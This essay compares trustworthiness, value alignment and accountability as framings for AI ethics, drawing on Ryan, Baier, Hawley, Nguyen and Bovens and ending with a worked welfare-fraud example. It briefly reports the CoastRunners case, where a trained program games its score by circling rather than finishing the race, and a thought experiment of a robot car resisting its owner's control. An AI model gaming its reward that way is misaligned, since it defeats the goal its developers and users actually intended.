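# Trustworthiness, Value Alignment or Accountability: Which Framing Suits AI Ethics?

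## What do trustworthiness, value alignment and accountability each ask for?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and govern artificial intelligence, and what they owe to those it affects. It covers systems as different as chatbots, hiring software and programs that estimate a patient's risk of addiction. Governments, companies and research institutes have written many codes of conduct for such systems. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) reviews roughly 100 of them. The codes have a good deal in common. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) cites a comparison of 36 such documents that found eight recurring themes, including privacy, fairness, safety and human control.

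Writers agree less about the framing, the central concept that organises all the other demands. Some choose trustworthiness and aim for AI that deserves people's trust. Others choose value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with chosen human intentions, interests or values. Others choose accountability and want the people and organisations behind AI to answer for their conduct to someone who can judge it.

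"Trustworthy AI" became a policy term in 2019, when a European Commission expert group presented its guidelines (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the phrase in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The watchdog group AlgorithmWatch and several Swiss ethicists objected to the term in their response to the European draft, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (Loi, Gießler and colleagues). The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

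### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers usually analyze trust as reliance plus some "extra factor". *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) introduces this analysis with two cases. A commuter relies on the bus because it always comes on time. A patient relies on a physician because she went to medical school and knows which drugs treat which illness, but most patients also expect their physician to act in their interest.

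Reliance, the simpler notion, means acting on the supposition that a person or thing will do something, whatever its motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many philosophers follow Richard Holton, for whom relying on an event means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do despite having doubts.

Annette Baier proposed distinguishing trust from mere reliance by how people may fittingly react when things go wrong. They may feel betrayed if they trusted, but only disappointed if they merely relied. A commuter whose bus breaks down has no reason to feel betrayed by the bus, though they may be angry with the people who run the bus company, which published a timetable and sold a ticket. But a patient who learns that the physician chose a drug to get a bonus from its manufacturer has every reason to feel betrayed, even if the drug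 worked.

Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Baier thought it was an expectation of goodwill. Critics reply that people trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. Her account also faces counterexamples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports little consensus. The disagreement matters for AI because software might satisfy one account and fail another.

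Trust is an attitude someone has towards a person or thing, while trustworthiness is that person or thing's quality of deserving trust. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years with no medical qualifications. Her patients very probably trusted her, though she did not deserve it. The opposite mistake is also common, as when listeners doubt an honest and competent speaker because of prejudice about the speaker's race or gender.

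Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for machines in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*: engineers may be able to make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot program anyone's trust in it. Increasing trust in AI and making AI more trustworthy are therefore separate goals. A government could try to increase trust with an advertising campaign, but making AI more trustworthy requires changing the systems or the organisations that run them.

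Trust is also a three-part relation, which Russell Hardin expresses as "A trusts B to do X". A patient (A) trusts a physician (B) to prescribe the right medicine (X), but would be unwise to trust the same physician to repair a car. Trustworthiness has the same structure, because a trustee is trustworthy to somebody in some matter.

The label "trustworthy AI" specifies only B, not the other two places. Loi and colleagues pointed out that even B is uncertain, because it could be the AI, the people behind it, or some combination.

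Durán and Pozzi mention a case that shows why the blanks in Hardin's formula matter. NarxCare, software widely used in the United States, scores patients on the probability that they will misuse pain medication or become addicted to it. The physician (A) trusts the software (B) to predict misuse. The patient is neither A nor B, but may go home in pain because of the score. A high score can also damage a different relation of trust, because the physician may stop believing what the patient says.

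### Value alignment

People who work on value alignment ask the technical question of how designers can encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them. They also ask the normative question of which values designers should encode, and whose.

A standard example of the technical difficulty comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score, and it steered its boat in circles, picking up points, and never finished the race. Everyone agreed that the aim of the race was to win, but the researchers had used the score as a stand-in for winning, and the program could collect points without winning.

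The normative question remains even when the engineering is perfect. Suppose a hospital refused opioids to every patient whose risk score exceeded a certain limit. A lower limit would leave more people in untreated pain but expose fewer to addiction. Software could apply any limit faultlessly, but choosing one requires weighing pain against addiction and deciding whether patients, physicians, insurers or legislators should do the weighing. In alignment terms, the question of who should decide concerns the system's principals, the people or groups on whose behalf it should act.

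Having systems infer values from examples of human behaviour does not avoid the choice of values, although some researchers hope it will. Somebody must still decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly, and no record of what people do can establish what they ought to do. The choice of values and the choice of training method also affect each other. Reinforcement learning, a common method, rewards a system for making a number as large as possible. This suits a moral theory based on maximising total happiness better than one in which certain acts are wrong whatever the total.

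The word "value" is loose, since a designer might aim at a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and these can conflict. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and notes that most research in the field has examined how to encode moral values in models. If so, researchers have worked more on this technical question than on which values to encode, although the field's name implies an answer to both.

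### Accountability

Alignment is about how a system will behave. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with accountability, or what happens when the system behaves badly, which only the institution around it can decide. Either can exist without the other, since a company that answers to nobody might run a well-behaved model, and a badly aligned model might be closely supervised.

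The most useful guide to what such an institution needs comes from outside AI. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, wrote about the European Union, where critics complained that officials escaped scrutiny. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

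The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Today the authorities answer to citizens instead.

Each part of Bovens's definition rules something out:

- The actor has an obligation. An organisation that is at liberty to offer any account it likes, or none, is not accountable, although the obligation can be informal.
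- There is a particular forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. Publishing information for the world at large is transparency, which a forum may need but which does not put anyone in a position to judge.
- The account concerns conduct, and comes after the fact. Consulting people before a decision may be valuable, but Bovens classes it as participation.
- Consequences are possible. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, because without the possibility of consequences the actor is merely providing information.

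He deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". In many countries an ombudsman has no formal power to punish but can still secure redress for a citizen. A forced resignation and the public embarrassment of having to explain oneself on television also count as consequences.

If a risk score harmed a patient, accountability in this sense would require an identifiable actor, perhaps the hospital that used the system (the deployer) or the software company that built it (the developer). That actor would have to justify its part in the decision to a body that could question its answer and act on it. Finding the actor can be hard when many people contributed to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. His definition also does not set the standard by which the body should judge. He observes that courts, auditors and parliaments apply different criteria to the same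 conduct and so are likely to reach different verdicts. A dispute about values can therefore reappear inside an accountability procedure.

### What makes a framing right

The three concepts overlap in practice. The European Commission lists accountability among seven requirements for trustworthy AI, alongside privacy and human oversight, and says that such AI should respect ethical values. A faulty risk score could be untrustworthy, misaligned with patients' interests, and something nobody answers for, all at the same time.

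The right framing should direct attention and duties well, even if it isn't the only true description. An investigator who starts from trustworthiness will probably look first at the software's error rate. One who starts from alignment will look at what the designers told the software to aim for, and one who starts from accountability will ask who signed the contract and where a patient can complain. Each may eventually get to the other matters, but time and money run out, and legislators tend to write duties about whatever they looked at first. Habits of thought also persist. Tafani argues in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* that even people who see whose interests a dominant narrative serves have trouble thinking outside it.

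This practical standard also counts conceptual mistakes against a framing, because they can lead people to assign duties to the wrong party. Duenser and Douglas warn that people who attribute ethical responsibility to an AI system obscure the responsibility of its developers, who may then find it easier to avoid accountability. This answers those who might call the standard too forgiving because a framing built on a mistake about what machines are must be wrong, however useful it proves. Metzinger's complaint was of this kind, since he holds that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

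Five questions turn the standard into tests:

1. Does the framing name who owes what to whom?
2. Does it raise the question of whose values a system serves?
3. Does it protect affected people, those whom a system's outputs touch though they neither chose nor use it?
4. Can an outsider check whether anyone has met its demands?
5. Does it resist use as publicity?

Naming who owes what to whom comes first because a duty assigned to no one tends to go undone. "The hospital must tell each patient why it refused treatment" specifies who must act and what they must do, which "AI should be fair" does not. Loi and colleagues asked the European drafters what a code for trustworthy AI offered that an ordinary ethical code did not, and a clear assignment of duties would have been a good answer.

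A framing passes the test about values if it makes the question hard to avoid, because otherwise someone may settle it unnoticed. The framing doesn't have to supply the answer, which is a matter for politics and moral argument. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, describes trustworthiness as a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it, including the companies in which AI development is concentrated. Margit Sutrop made a related complaint about the European guidelines in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), finding it unclear how their values had been selected.

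Affected people need a test of their own because they are easy to forget. Reinhardt found that corporate guidelines tend to emphasise the trust of clients, customers and users, the people a company has to persuade. A patient with a risk score or a job applicant rejected by software often belongs to none of these groups. The OECD text is better on this point. It counts everyone affected by AI, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder, and calls for people harmed by an output to have the information they need to challenge it.

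Broad concepts do worst when it comes to checking. In Reinhardt's sample of guidelines, authors tied trustworthiness to so many good things that it risked becoming a buzzword, and they rarely discussed what to do when two of those things conflict, as transparency and privacy can. Without an order of priority, a developer can excuse almost any choice by pointing to one of them. Bovens adopted his narrow definition partly because researchers can establish whether a forum exists and has powers far more easily than whether an agency is "responsive". However, a framing that admits only things that are easy to check, such as error rates and signed forms, may pass this test by neglecting the values that the second one is about.

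The last test concerns ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible while avoiding binding limits. In the Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), Metzinger accused large technology firms of paying for academic ethics research to create an illusion of action and stall regulation. Commercial appeal does not prove bad faith. The OECD openly hopes to make trustworthiness a "competitive parameter". A hygiene certificate in a restaurant window also brings in customers, but an inspector awards it and can take it away.

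All three words can be misused. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites critics who think that talk of alignment helps developers evade accountability, and Bovens called accountability one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against". The framings can differ in how much a company risks by using the word falsely.

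## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, so nobody should call one trustworthy. Ryan (2020) argues for this view in *In AI We Trust*. He was answering the European Commission's expert group, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it and the wider systems in which it operates. Ryan accepts that people and organisations can be trusted, and objects only to trust in the technology.

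His argument depends on a link between trust and trustworthiness. Something can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it, but it must be the kind of thing that people can trust. If AI is not that kind of thing, all trust in it is misplaced, however well it works.

### Three accounts of trust and five components

Ryan divides theories of trust into three groups, which differ over the trustee's motives:

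- On the rational account, trusting people means predicting from the evidence that they will do what the trustor wants. Why they do it is irrelevant.
- On the affective account, the trustor expects the trustee to act out of goodwill. The philosopher Karen Jones adds that the thought of somebody counting on them should move the trustee to act.
- On the normative account, the trustor expects trustees to do what they ought to do, and can blame them if they fail.

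Suppose a man tells a friend a secret. He might trust her because she has never revealed one (rational), because she cares about him (affective), or because she agreed to keep it and so has an obligation to him (normative). He might have all three reasons.

Ryan then lists five components of trust. In the table, A is the trustor, B is the trustee and X is the task.

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it? |
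|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A believes that B is competent to do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| B can betray A | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| A believes that B has a suitable motive | Not required | Goodwill towards A | Commitment to the relationship with A | No |

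The first three conditions for trust pose little difficulty for AI. Many people fear self-driving cars, but confidence can grow, as it did with trains and telephones. Competence is a matter of engineering, and programs improve. People are clearly vulnerable, since what an AI system does may harm even those who never give it a task.

It is harder to show that an AI system can betray someone. By Baier's test, a computer that won't start can only disappoint its owner, not betray them. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, so he tells Johnny Bot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to accuse Johnny Bot of betrayal, because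 its code did not allow it to do anything else.

The last component, motive, rules AI out in two ways. The affective account requires a trustee that can feel, and Ryan argues that nothing matters to a system without feelings, so someone's trust cannot motivate it. The normative account requires a trustee that understands what others expect, can choose whether to do it, and can fairly be blamed. The choice matters because trustees sometimes ought to break a trust. A friend who promised to keep a secret should call the police on learning that the secret is a kidnapped politician in the basement. In Ryan's view, software cannot bear responsibility for such a choice.

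AI therefore satisfies only the rational account. The argument depends on Ryan's claim that this account describes reliance, not trust. He supports it with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal action. They can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill, who observed that trust often doesn't match the record. Enemies, for example, sign peace treaties after years of broken promises. Competent observers who see the same record should agree on how reliable someone is, but they need not agree on whether to trust them.

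The employer example is less decisive than it looks, because on Hawley's account of trust, which ignores motives, the staff could trust their employer to meet his commitment to treat them fairly. But dropping the example doesn't show that AI can be trusted. A program doesn't make commitments as an employer does, so anyone who prefers Hawley's account still has to explain how software could acquire one.

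Tavani and Buechner more modestly propose that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan replies that bidders trust the company to deal with fraud and only rely on the website to work. Just as airline passengers who get bad service can resent the airline without resenting any particular employee, people can trust eBay without trusting each of its algorithms.

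### What harm could the word do?

If this were only a point about vocabulary, policymakers could ignore it. Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy does damage in three ways.

Calling an AI system trustworthy diminishes trust between people by reducing it to a prediction of performance. Durán and Pozzi report that DeCamp and Tilburt raise a similar worry about medicine. If patients learn to think of trust as accuracy, and a program is more accurate than their physician, they may trust the physician less, even though she can care about them and the program can't.

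The word also encourages people to treat machines as if they had human feelings and moral capacities.

Finally, it diverts responsibility from the people who build and use AI. Ryan gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because of a fault in its decision-making software. He thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility by saying the car decided for itself. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, has warned that companies will blame a system's autonomy to escape liability.

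The third harm is the most serious, because it could leave an injured person with nobody to claim against. But all three are predictions about how people will behave after hearing the word "trust", and the evidence is mixed. *Making Trust Safe for AI* (Viehoff, 2023) cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought trust applied to AI were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. It also cites experiments in which young adults attributed more agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous than older adults did. So some people do make the mistake Ryan fears, but the word "trust" may not cause it.

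### Negligent or incoherent

Ryan's three groups leave out a theory that suits machines much better. On C. Thi Nguyen's account, as Viehoff presents it, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. Someone who trusts a thing readily accepts that it will do its job and tends to dismiss doubts about it. People can take this attitude to a friend, a rope or the ground under their feet. A climber who trusts her rope thinks about the next hold instead of the rope. Nguyen regards this as a normal way of coping with life, since nobody could get much done while checking everything.

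On this theory people can trust AI, but critics of "trustworthy AI" pose a dilemma about whether policymakers should want them to. If trust means no longer asking questions, then trying to bring it about is negligent, because software that sorts people into categories can reproduce old prejudices and the officials who approve it must keep paying attention to it. If trust instead requires goodwill or some other social motive, then trying to earn it for AI is incoherent, because AI has no such motives.

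A defender might answer that officials are a small minority. Most people have no part in regulating AI, and it would be good if they could stop worrying about it. The critics can agree, because these people would be trusting the system of regulation rather than the AI itself, just as someone who boards a plane without thinking about its engines is counting on the inspectors.

Another response is to define "trustworthy" in purely statistical terms. A medical program is then trustworthy if its outputs give a physician good reason to believe something, and its error rate measures how good that reason is. Suppose an oncologist is right about chemotherapy in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a program is right in 990. If they disagree about a patient, the program would seem to be the better guide.

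The critics reply that an error rate shows how often a system is wrong, but not what kind of mistakes it makes. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked almost the same, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such mistakes can also happen with unaltered pictures. They are strange because people cannot see what caused them and because the answer is wildly wrong. A man who recognised cubes almost perfectly but occasionally called one a hippopotamus would soon lose everybody's confidence. Physicians can usually judge a colleague without considering what kind of mistakes he makes, because they make similar ones themselves, but they have to consider it when they judge software.

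Durán and Pozzi raise a difficulty for computational reliabilism, the view that a good record and sound scientific practice can justify believing a program's outputs even if nobody understands how it works. A program with an excellent record might misclassify one cancer patient as healthy. The program still counts as reliable on this view, but the patient's physician may reasonably wonder whether to keep using it.

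These are good reasons to study a program's errors as well as count them, but they don't show that the statistical goal is a bad one. A hospital that rejected every program capable of strange errors might have to use a less accurate one, and more of its patients would get the wrong treatment. The hospital has to compare the harm from the two kinds of error and then decide how far to rely on the software, which fits Ryan's recommendation to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

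### Replies from function, delegation and monitoring

Several philosophers think people can trust AI, and they reject different steps in the critics' reasoning. Some deny that trustworthiness requires a human-like psychology. They define it as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts get obligations from their functions. A knife ought to cut, partly because its designer meant it to and partly because cutting is why people have kept making knives. If the designer's intention conflicts with this history, the history takes priority. A cancer-detection program that cannot recognise common tumours is therefore untrustworthy even if its designer left them out on purpose, because people keep making such programs to find tumours.

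This theory has an advantage over the policy documents, which list good properties without giving a reason for grouping them. It can explain why a requirement applies to one system and not another. A program that scores loan applicants should perhaps be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their chances, but a diagnostic program may not need to be explainable to patients who could not follow the explanation.

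But some functions are bad for the people they affect. A video site keeps using its recommendation program because the program keeps people watching, and it may do so by steering them towards conspiracy theories. It fulfils its function very well, so the theory implies that it is trustworthy. In Hardin's terms, it may deserve the company's trust but not the viewer's. Loan software raises the same problem, since a lender may be satisfied with high overall accuracy even if the program often misjudges applicants from a small minority.

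Defenders could restrict the theory to programs whose function is to represent the world accurately, such as those that detect tumours or recognise faces. But then they couldn't call a good code-writing program trustworthy, because its function is to produce something useful. A more promising revision derives a system's obligations from its role in a social practice. Medical diagnosis, for example, helps patients give informed consent. On this view, if physicians leave so much of the reasoning to a program that they can no longer explain a diagnosis, the program acquires an obligation to explain it. This gives better results, but only because it appeals to the norms that ought to govern medicine. People still have to decide what those norms are, and facts about the program's function can't settle that question.

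Philip Nickel accepts that trust involves moral expectations, but denies that the trusted thing must itself bear the moral responsibility. Durán and Pozzi explain his discretionary account using the example of a program that estimates whether a patient will need intensive care after surgery. A physician who lets the program answer this question gives it discretion, which means limited authority over something that matters. She expects it to work as it should, but the developers are the ones obliged to make sure that it does, and she trusts them through the program.

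This may not be trust in the program at all. Viehoff objects that somebody who feels betrayed by the engineer who designed their phone must have been trusting the engineer, not the phone. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, describes a simpler view, on which "trust in technology" is just shorthand for trust in the people responsible. On this view, someone who crosses a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. Ryan could accept everything Nickel says about who owes what, and still disagree with him about whether the physician "trusts" the program or trusts the developers and relies on their program.

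Andrea Ferrario and colleagues argue that a theory of trust can leave out motives and still distinguish trust from reliance. As Durán and Pozzi describe this account, a physician first checks a program's recommendations. After enough good results, she stops looking for further evidence, and her reliance becomes "simple trust". Durán and Pozzi doubt that anything important has changed, because people rely on many things without monitoring them.

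The theory also gives odd results for human beings. The people of Königsberg supposedly planned part of their day around Immanuel Kant's walk, which he took at the same time every day. Baier used them as an example of people who rely on somebody without trusting him. As Viehoff points out, Ferrario and Nguyen would have to say that the townspeople trusted Kant once they stopped checking, even though they expected nothing from him. Defenders could answer that their concept of trust draws a different and equally useful distinction.

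### Should the concept of trust be wider?

If both concepts are workable, the remaining question is which one people would do better to use. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, defends the narrower concept by appealing to the function of trust, which is to help people overcome their vulnerability to one another. Trust can do this because trustees respond to it. Telling a colleague "I'm counting on you" gives them a new reason to finish the job, but saying it to a lift has no effect.

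This also answers the common objection that excluding AI is arbitrary because people seem able to trust dogs and institutions. Al replies that animals and institutions can be responsive to trust, whereas narrow AI, the kind built for particular tasks, cannot.

Viehoff treats the choice as a problem of conceptual engineering, the practice of asking which concept would be best to have rather than which one people already use. A good concept of trust should separate trust from reliance, explain why people cooperate, make sense of their feelings when trust fails, and account for distrust. Viehoff finds that a concept reserved for agents and one that also covers machines can each do all four, as long as everybody knows which one they are using. Al's concept helps people identify whom they can motivate by trusting them, while Nguyen's helps them identify where they have stopped being vigilant.

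In practice people mix the two. They may say that they trust a chatbot in Nguyen's sense and then start expecting goodwill from it. This confusion worries Ryan and Al. Viehoff thinks that banning the word "trust" would have its own drawback, because people cannot distrust something that they cannot trust. They could only decline to rely on it. When large companies impose technology that is hard to understand, people may need a stronger attitude, including suspicion and even resentment.

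Viehoff adds an argument from "therapeutic" trust, which people extend in the hope of making someone trustworthy. A parent might leave a teenager in charge of the house partly for this reason. Similarly, customers who publicly say they trust or distrust a product tell its makers they will judge it by moral standards. If philosophers persuade everyone that trust in technology is a category mistake, a company can reply that these customers only ever relied on the product.

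The argument from distrust is weaker than it seems, because critics of "trustworthy AI" can still distrust the company behind a system. Ryan wants organisations to be trustworthy, so he can also call them untrustworthy. Resentment also makes more sense towards a company, which can apologise or change its product, than towards software. People don't need distrust to be careful, since an inspector can test a lift every month without distrusting it. A wider concept of trust would help mostly when users can see the machine but don't know who is behind it. Viehoff in the end leans towards moderate accounts such as Nickel's, which let people speak of trusting a machine without giving up moral expectations.

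### Do autonomous agents change the argument?

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI because in 2020 he considered general AI speculative. Al's conclusion is also limited to narrow AI. Developers have since built general-purpose models that plan and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, so some of Ryan's and Al's premises may no longer hold.

AI already met some components of trust, and it now meets them more easily. An agent that can send messages, edit files and spend money can harm its user in more ways than a program that produces a score.

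Some of the reasons for denying that AI can betray anyone fit today's models poorly. Tavani excused Johnny Bot because of the code built into it, and Ryan described AI's emotional reactions as programmed in advance. Today's models learn most of their behaviour from data, and their developers cannot list beforehand everything they will do. But the weather is also hard to predict, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that a model makes free choices.

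An agent's skill at planning is little evidence for or against the premise about feeling, because an agent can make a plan that serves its user's interests whether or not it feels anything. Anyone who thinks current models have feelings needs separate evidence.

Responsibility is more complicated. An agent may be able to state the rule it broke and explain why the rule exists, which older software could not do. But it can't compensate somebody whose savings it has lost, because it has no money of its own. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does, and greater autonomy makes his worry more pressing. Ryan replies that companies choose to release their products, and any company that puts a product on the market has to make sure it doesn't harm people, however much control the developers have.

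Al's premise about responsiveness is the most open to challenge. A language model's answer can change when a user writes that a great deal depends on it, which looks a little like responding to trust. Some agents may already respond to trust if that only means behaving differently on learning that somebody is counting on them. But if it means caring that somebody is, the argument again depends on whether AI systems can feel.

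A few philosophers had attributed a weak form of agency to AI before such systems became common. Durán and Pozzi describe how Starke and colleagues borrow the example of the "Berlin key" from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Its owner cannot take this door key out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to make people lock up, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense, and they think AI systems qualify too. Durán and Pozzi ask whether agency this minimal can support the expectations that come with trust. That seems unlikely, since nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary. An agent that plans its own steps is far more capable than a key, but defenders of the theory would need to explain which of its added abilities make it answerable.

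Autonomy makes the dilemma sharper. People hand tasks to agents largely so that they don't have to watch, so they are likely to adopt the unquestioning attitude. The more an agent can do unobserved, the more negligent that attitude becomes. Nickel's idea of discretion also fits agents better than it fits a program that estimates a risk. A user who lets an agent choose and pay for a flight has given it authority over something of value, and needs to know which company will answer for a bad choice.

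### Keeping the label

"Trustworthy AI" could still be a usable label even if the critics are right. A statistician can call data trustworthy without attributing goodwill to them, and a government could likewise use "trustworthy AI" as the name for systems that meet a list of requirements. Each requirement might make sense even if Metzinger is right that the phrase is nonsense when read literally.

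Freiman shares many of the critics' concerns but expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to survive. By 2022 the United States, China and the European Union were already building policy on it, and far more people work on AI than read philosophy of trust. Freiman thinks correcting them all would waste effort that ethicists could put into asking who holds power over AI and why some communities distrust it.

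"Reliable AI" would also be a poor substitute for "trustworthy AI", because a system can work reliably without the privacy, human oversight or accountability on the European list. For example, a hiring program could consistently reject qualified women. Regulators who adopted Ryan's term would need another one for the items on the list that aren't about performance.

They can learn from him to assign every duty in a draft to a person or an organisation, never to the AI system itself. This rule works just as well in a document called "trustworthy AI".

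## Does talk of trust leave out whose values a system serves?

A rule that assigns every duty to a person or an organisation doesn't settle what the duties should be or whose interests they should protect. Margit Sutrop, a philosopher at the University of Tartu, raised this problem in 2019, soon after the European Commission's expert group presented its guidelines. In *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* she argues that the guidelines treat building trust as a shared aim without explaining what trust is or how to build and maintain it, and that they ignore the distinction between trust and reliance. She also objects that they leave unclear how the drafters selected the values that AI should respect, and what should happen when those values conflict.

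A good definition of trust would resolve the complaints about trust and reliance. Reinhardt noticed the same gap three years later. Nearly everyone seemed to agree that AI should be trustworthy, but few were clear about what that involved. The complaint about values is more serious, because no definition of trust can resolve it. A drafter could adopt Hawley's account or Nguyen's, apply it consistently, and still not know whether software that checks benefit claims should give more weight to catching fraud or to leaving honest people alone.

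Several philosophers hold that reasons to trust someone are also reasons not to take precautions or weigh the evidence about whether they deserve trust. For example, a woman who trusts her husband has a reason not to read his messages. In a talk also called *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, Sutrop asks whether it is rational to be against taking precautions with AI, since it can bring serious risks.

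This resembles Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, but it matters who bears the risk. If a climber trusts her rope and it breaks, she is the one who falls. She fits the description of trust in Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), where people who trust accept that someone could harm them and are confident that it won't happen. A caseworker who stops checking a program's output, however, has accepted a risk on behalf of claimants who may not know that the program exists.

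### The argument in steps

Sutrop was criticising one document. A more general argument against the trustworthiness framing starts from Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X":

1. The trustor (A) has a particular task (X) in mind, and a trustee is trustworthy to A if it deserves A's trust to do that task.
2. When an organisation puts an AI system to use, the trustor is usually the organisation or its staff, and they choose the task.
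3. Affected people often have no place in the formula. They are neither A nor B, and a description of X need not mention them.
4. A system can do the chosen task dependably and still wrong affected people.
5. A system can therefore deserve its deployer's trust while wronging affected people.
6. So an assessor can establish that a system is trustworthy without asking whose values it serves.

The argument applies to people as well as machines. Baier observes that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust just as justice and fellowship do. A getaway driver who always arrives on time and never talks to the police deserves the gang's trust, but his trustworthiness does not benefit the people the gang robs.

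The argument also depends little on what trust requires beyond reliance. On Baier's account, the trustee needs goodwill only towards the trustor, and the driver may be devoted to the gang. On Hawley's account, the driver needs a commitment to do the job, which he has. Philosophers can therefore disagree about whether AI is capable of goodwill or commitment and still accept the argument.

The last step is the most open to challenge, because the concept of trust does not stop a conscientious assessor from asking about affected people. The argument shows only that the assessor could skip the question and still use the word "trustworthy" correctly. That is still a weakness in the framing if a good framing should make the question about values hard to avoid, so its defenders have to explain what would lead an assessor to ask it.

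### Two settings for a benefits office

An invented example shows what an assessor could miss. Suppose a welfare office wants software to pick out claims for investigation, as the city of Amsterdam once did. The office has 1,000 claimants, and 50 of them are ineligible. The software has two settings:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claimants caught | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Ineligible claimants missed | 10 | 25 |
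| Eligible claimants wrongly flagged | 60 of 950 | 10 of 950 |
| Total errors | 70 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 96.5% |

Suppose that both settings perform exactly like this every year, so that nobody can doubt their reliability. The office still has to choose one.

Setting 2 is more accurate, but accuracy is an odd guide here. A program that never flagged anyone would make only 50 errors, so it would be 95% accurate, which is better than setting 1. Accuracy counts every error as equally bad, but missing an ineligible claimant costs the public money, while a needless investigation harms an honest claimant.

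The office could instead give each kind of error its own cost. Let a missed case cost 5 units and a wrongful investigation cost *w* units. The total losses are then:

- Setting 1: (10 × 5) + 60*w* = 50 + 60*w*
- Setting 2: (25 × 5) + 10*w* = 125 + 10*w*

The two are equal when 50*w* = 75, or *w* = 1.5. The office does better with setting 1 below that figure and setting 2 above it. If *w* is more than 12.5, the office does best to flag nobody, since missing all 50 cases comes to only 250 units.

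The choice therefore depends on *w*. Testing the software cannot determine *w*, because its value depends on how bad it is for an innocent person to miss a rent payment while an official goes through their bank statements. The office might count only its own staff's time and set *w* at 1. Setting 1 then loses 110 units and setting 2 loses 135, so the office would pick setting 1. A claimants' association might accept the same reliability figures but also count the missed rent and the worry, and set *w* at 4. The losses then become 290 and 165, so the association would prefer setting 2.

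The office can't avoid the problem by choosing the more accurate setting. That choice treats a wrongful investigation as being as bad as a missed case, which makes *w* 5. That may be a reasonable figure, but the office would have adopted it without anybody discussing it.

Investigating a claimant is not in itself wrong, since any office that pays benefits has to check some claims and will sometimes suspect honest people. The office in this example did wrong by setting *w* at 1 because the claimants' losses don't appear in its budget. Another office might weigh those losses carefully and still set *w* at 1, perhaps because fraud was threatening the whole scheme. The two offices would run the same software with the same results, so an assessor who examined only the software could not tell which office had ignored the claimants.

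The calculation also leaves out some hard questions. It uses one value of *w* for everyone, although an investigation hurts a family without savings more than a family with some. It doesn't account for how the errors are distributed, and many people would object if most of the 60 honest claimants came from one ethnic minority, even if the total loss was low. Some people would refuse to do the calculation because they think officials should never investigate anyone without specific evidence against them. Each of these questions is also about values, so a more realistic calculation would need more value judgments.

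### Trustworthy for whom?

Defenders of the framing can accept the example and reply that it uses the formula carelessly. The trustor, A, can be the claimants as well as the welfare office, in which case the software has to deserve the claimants' trust too.

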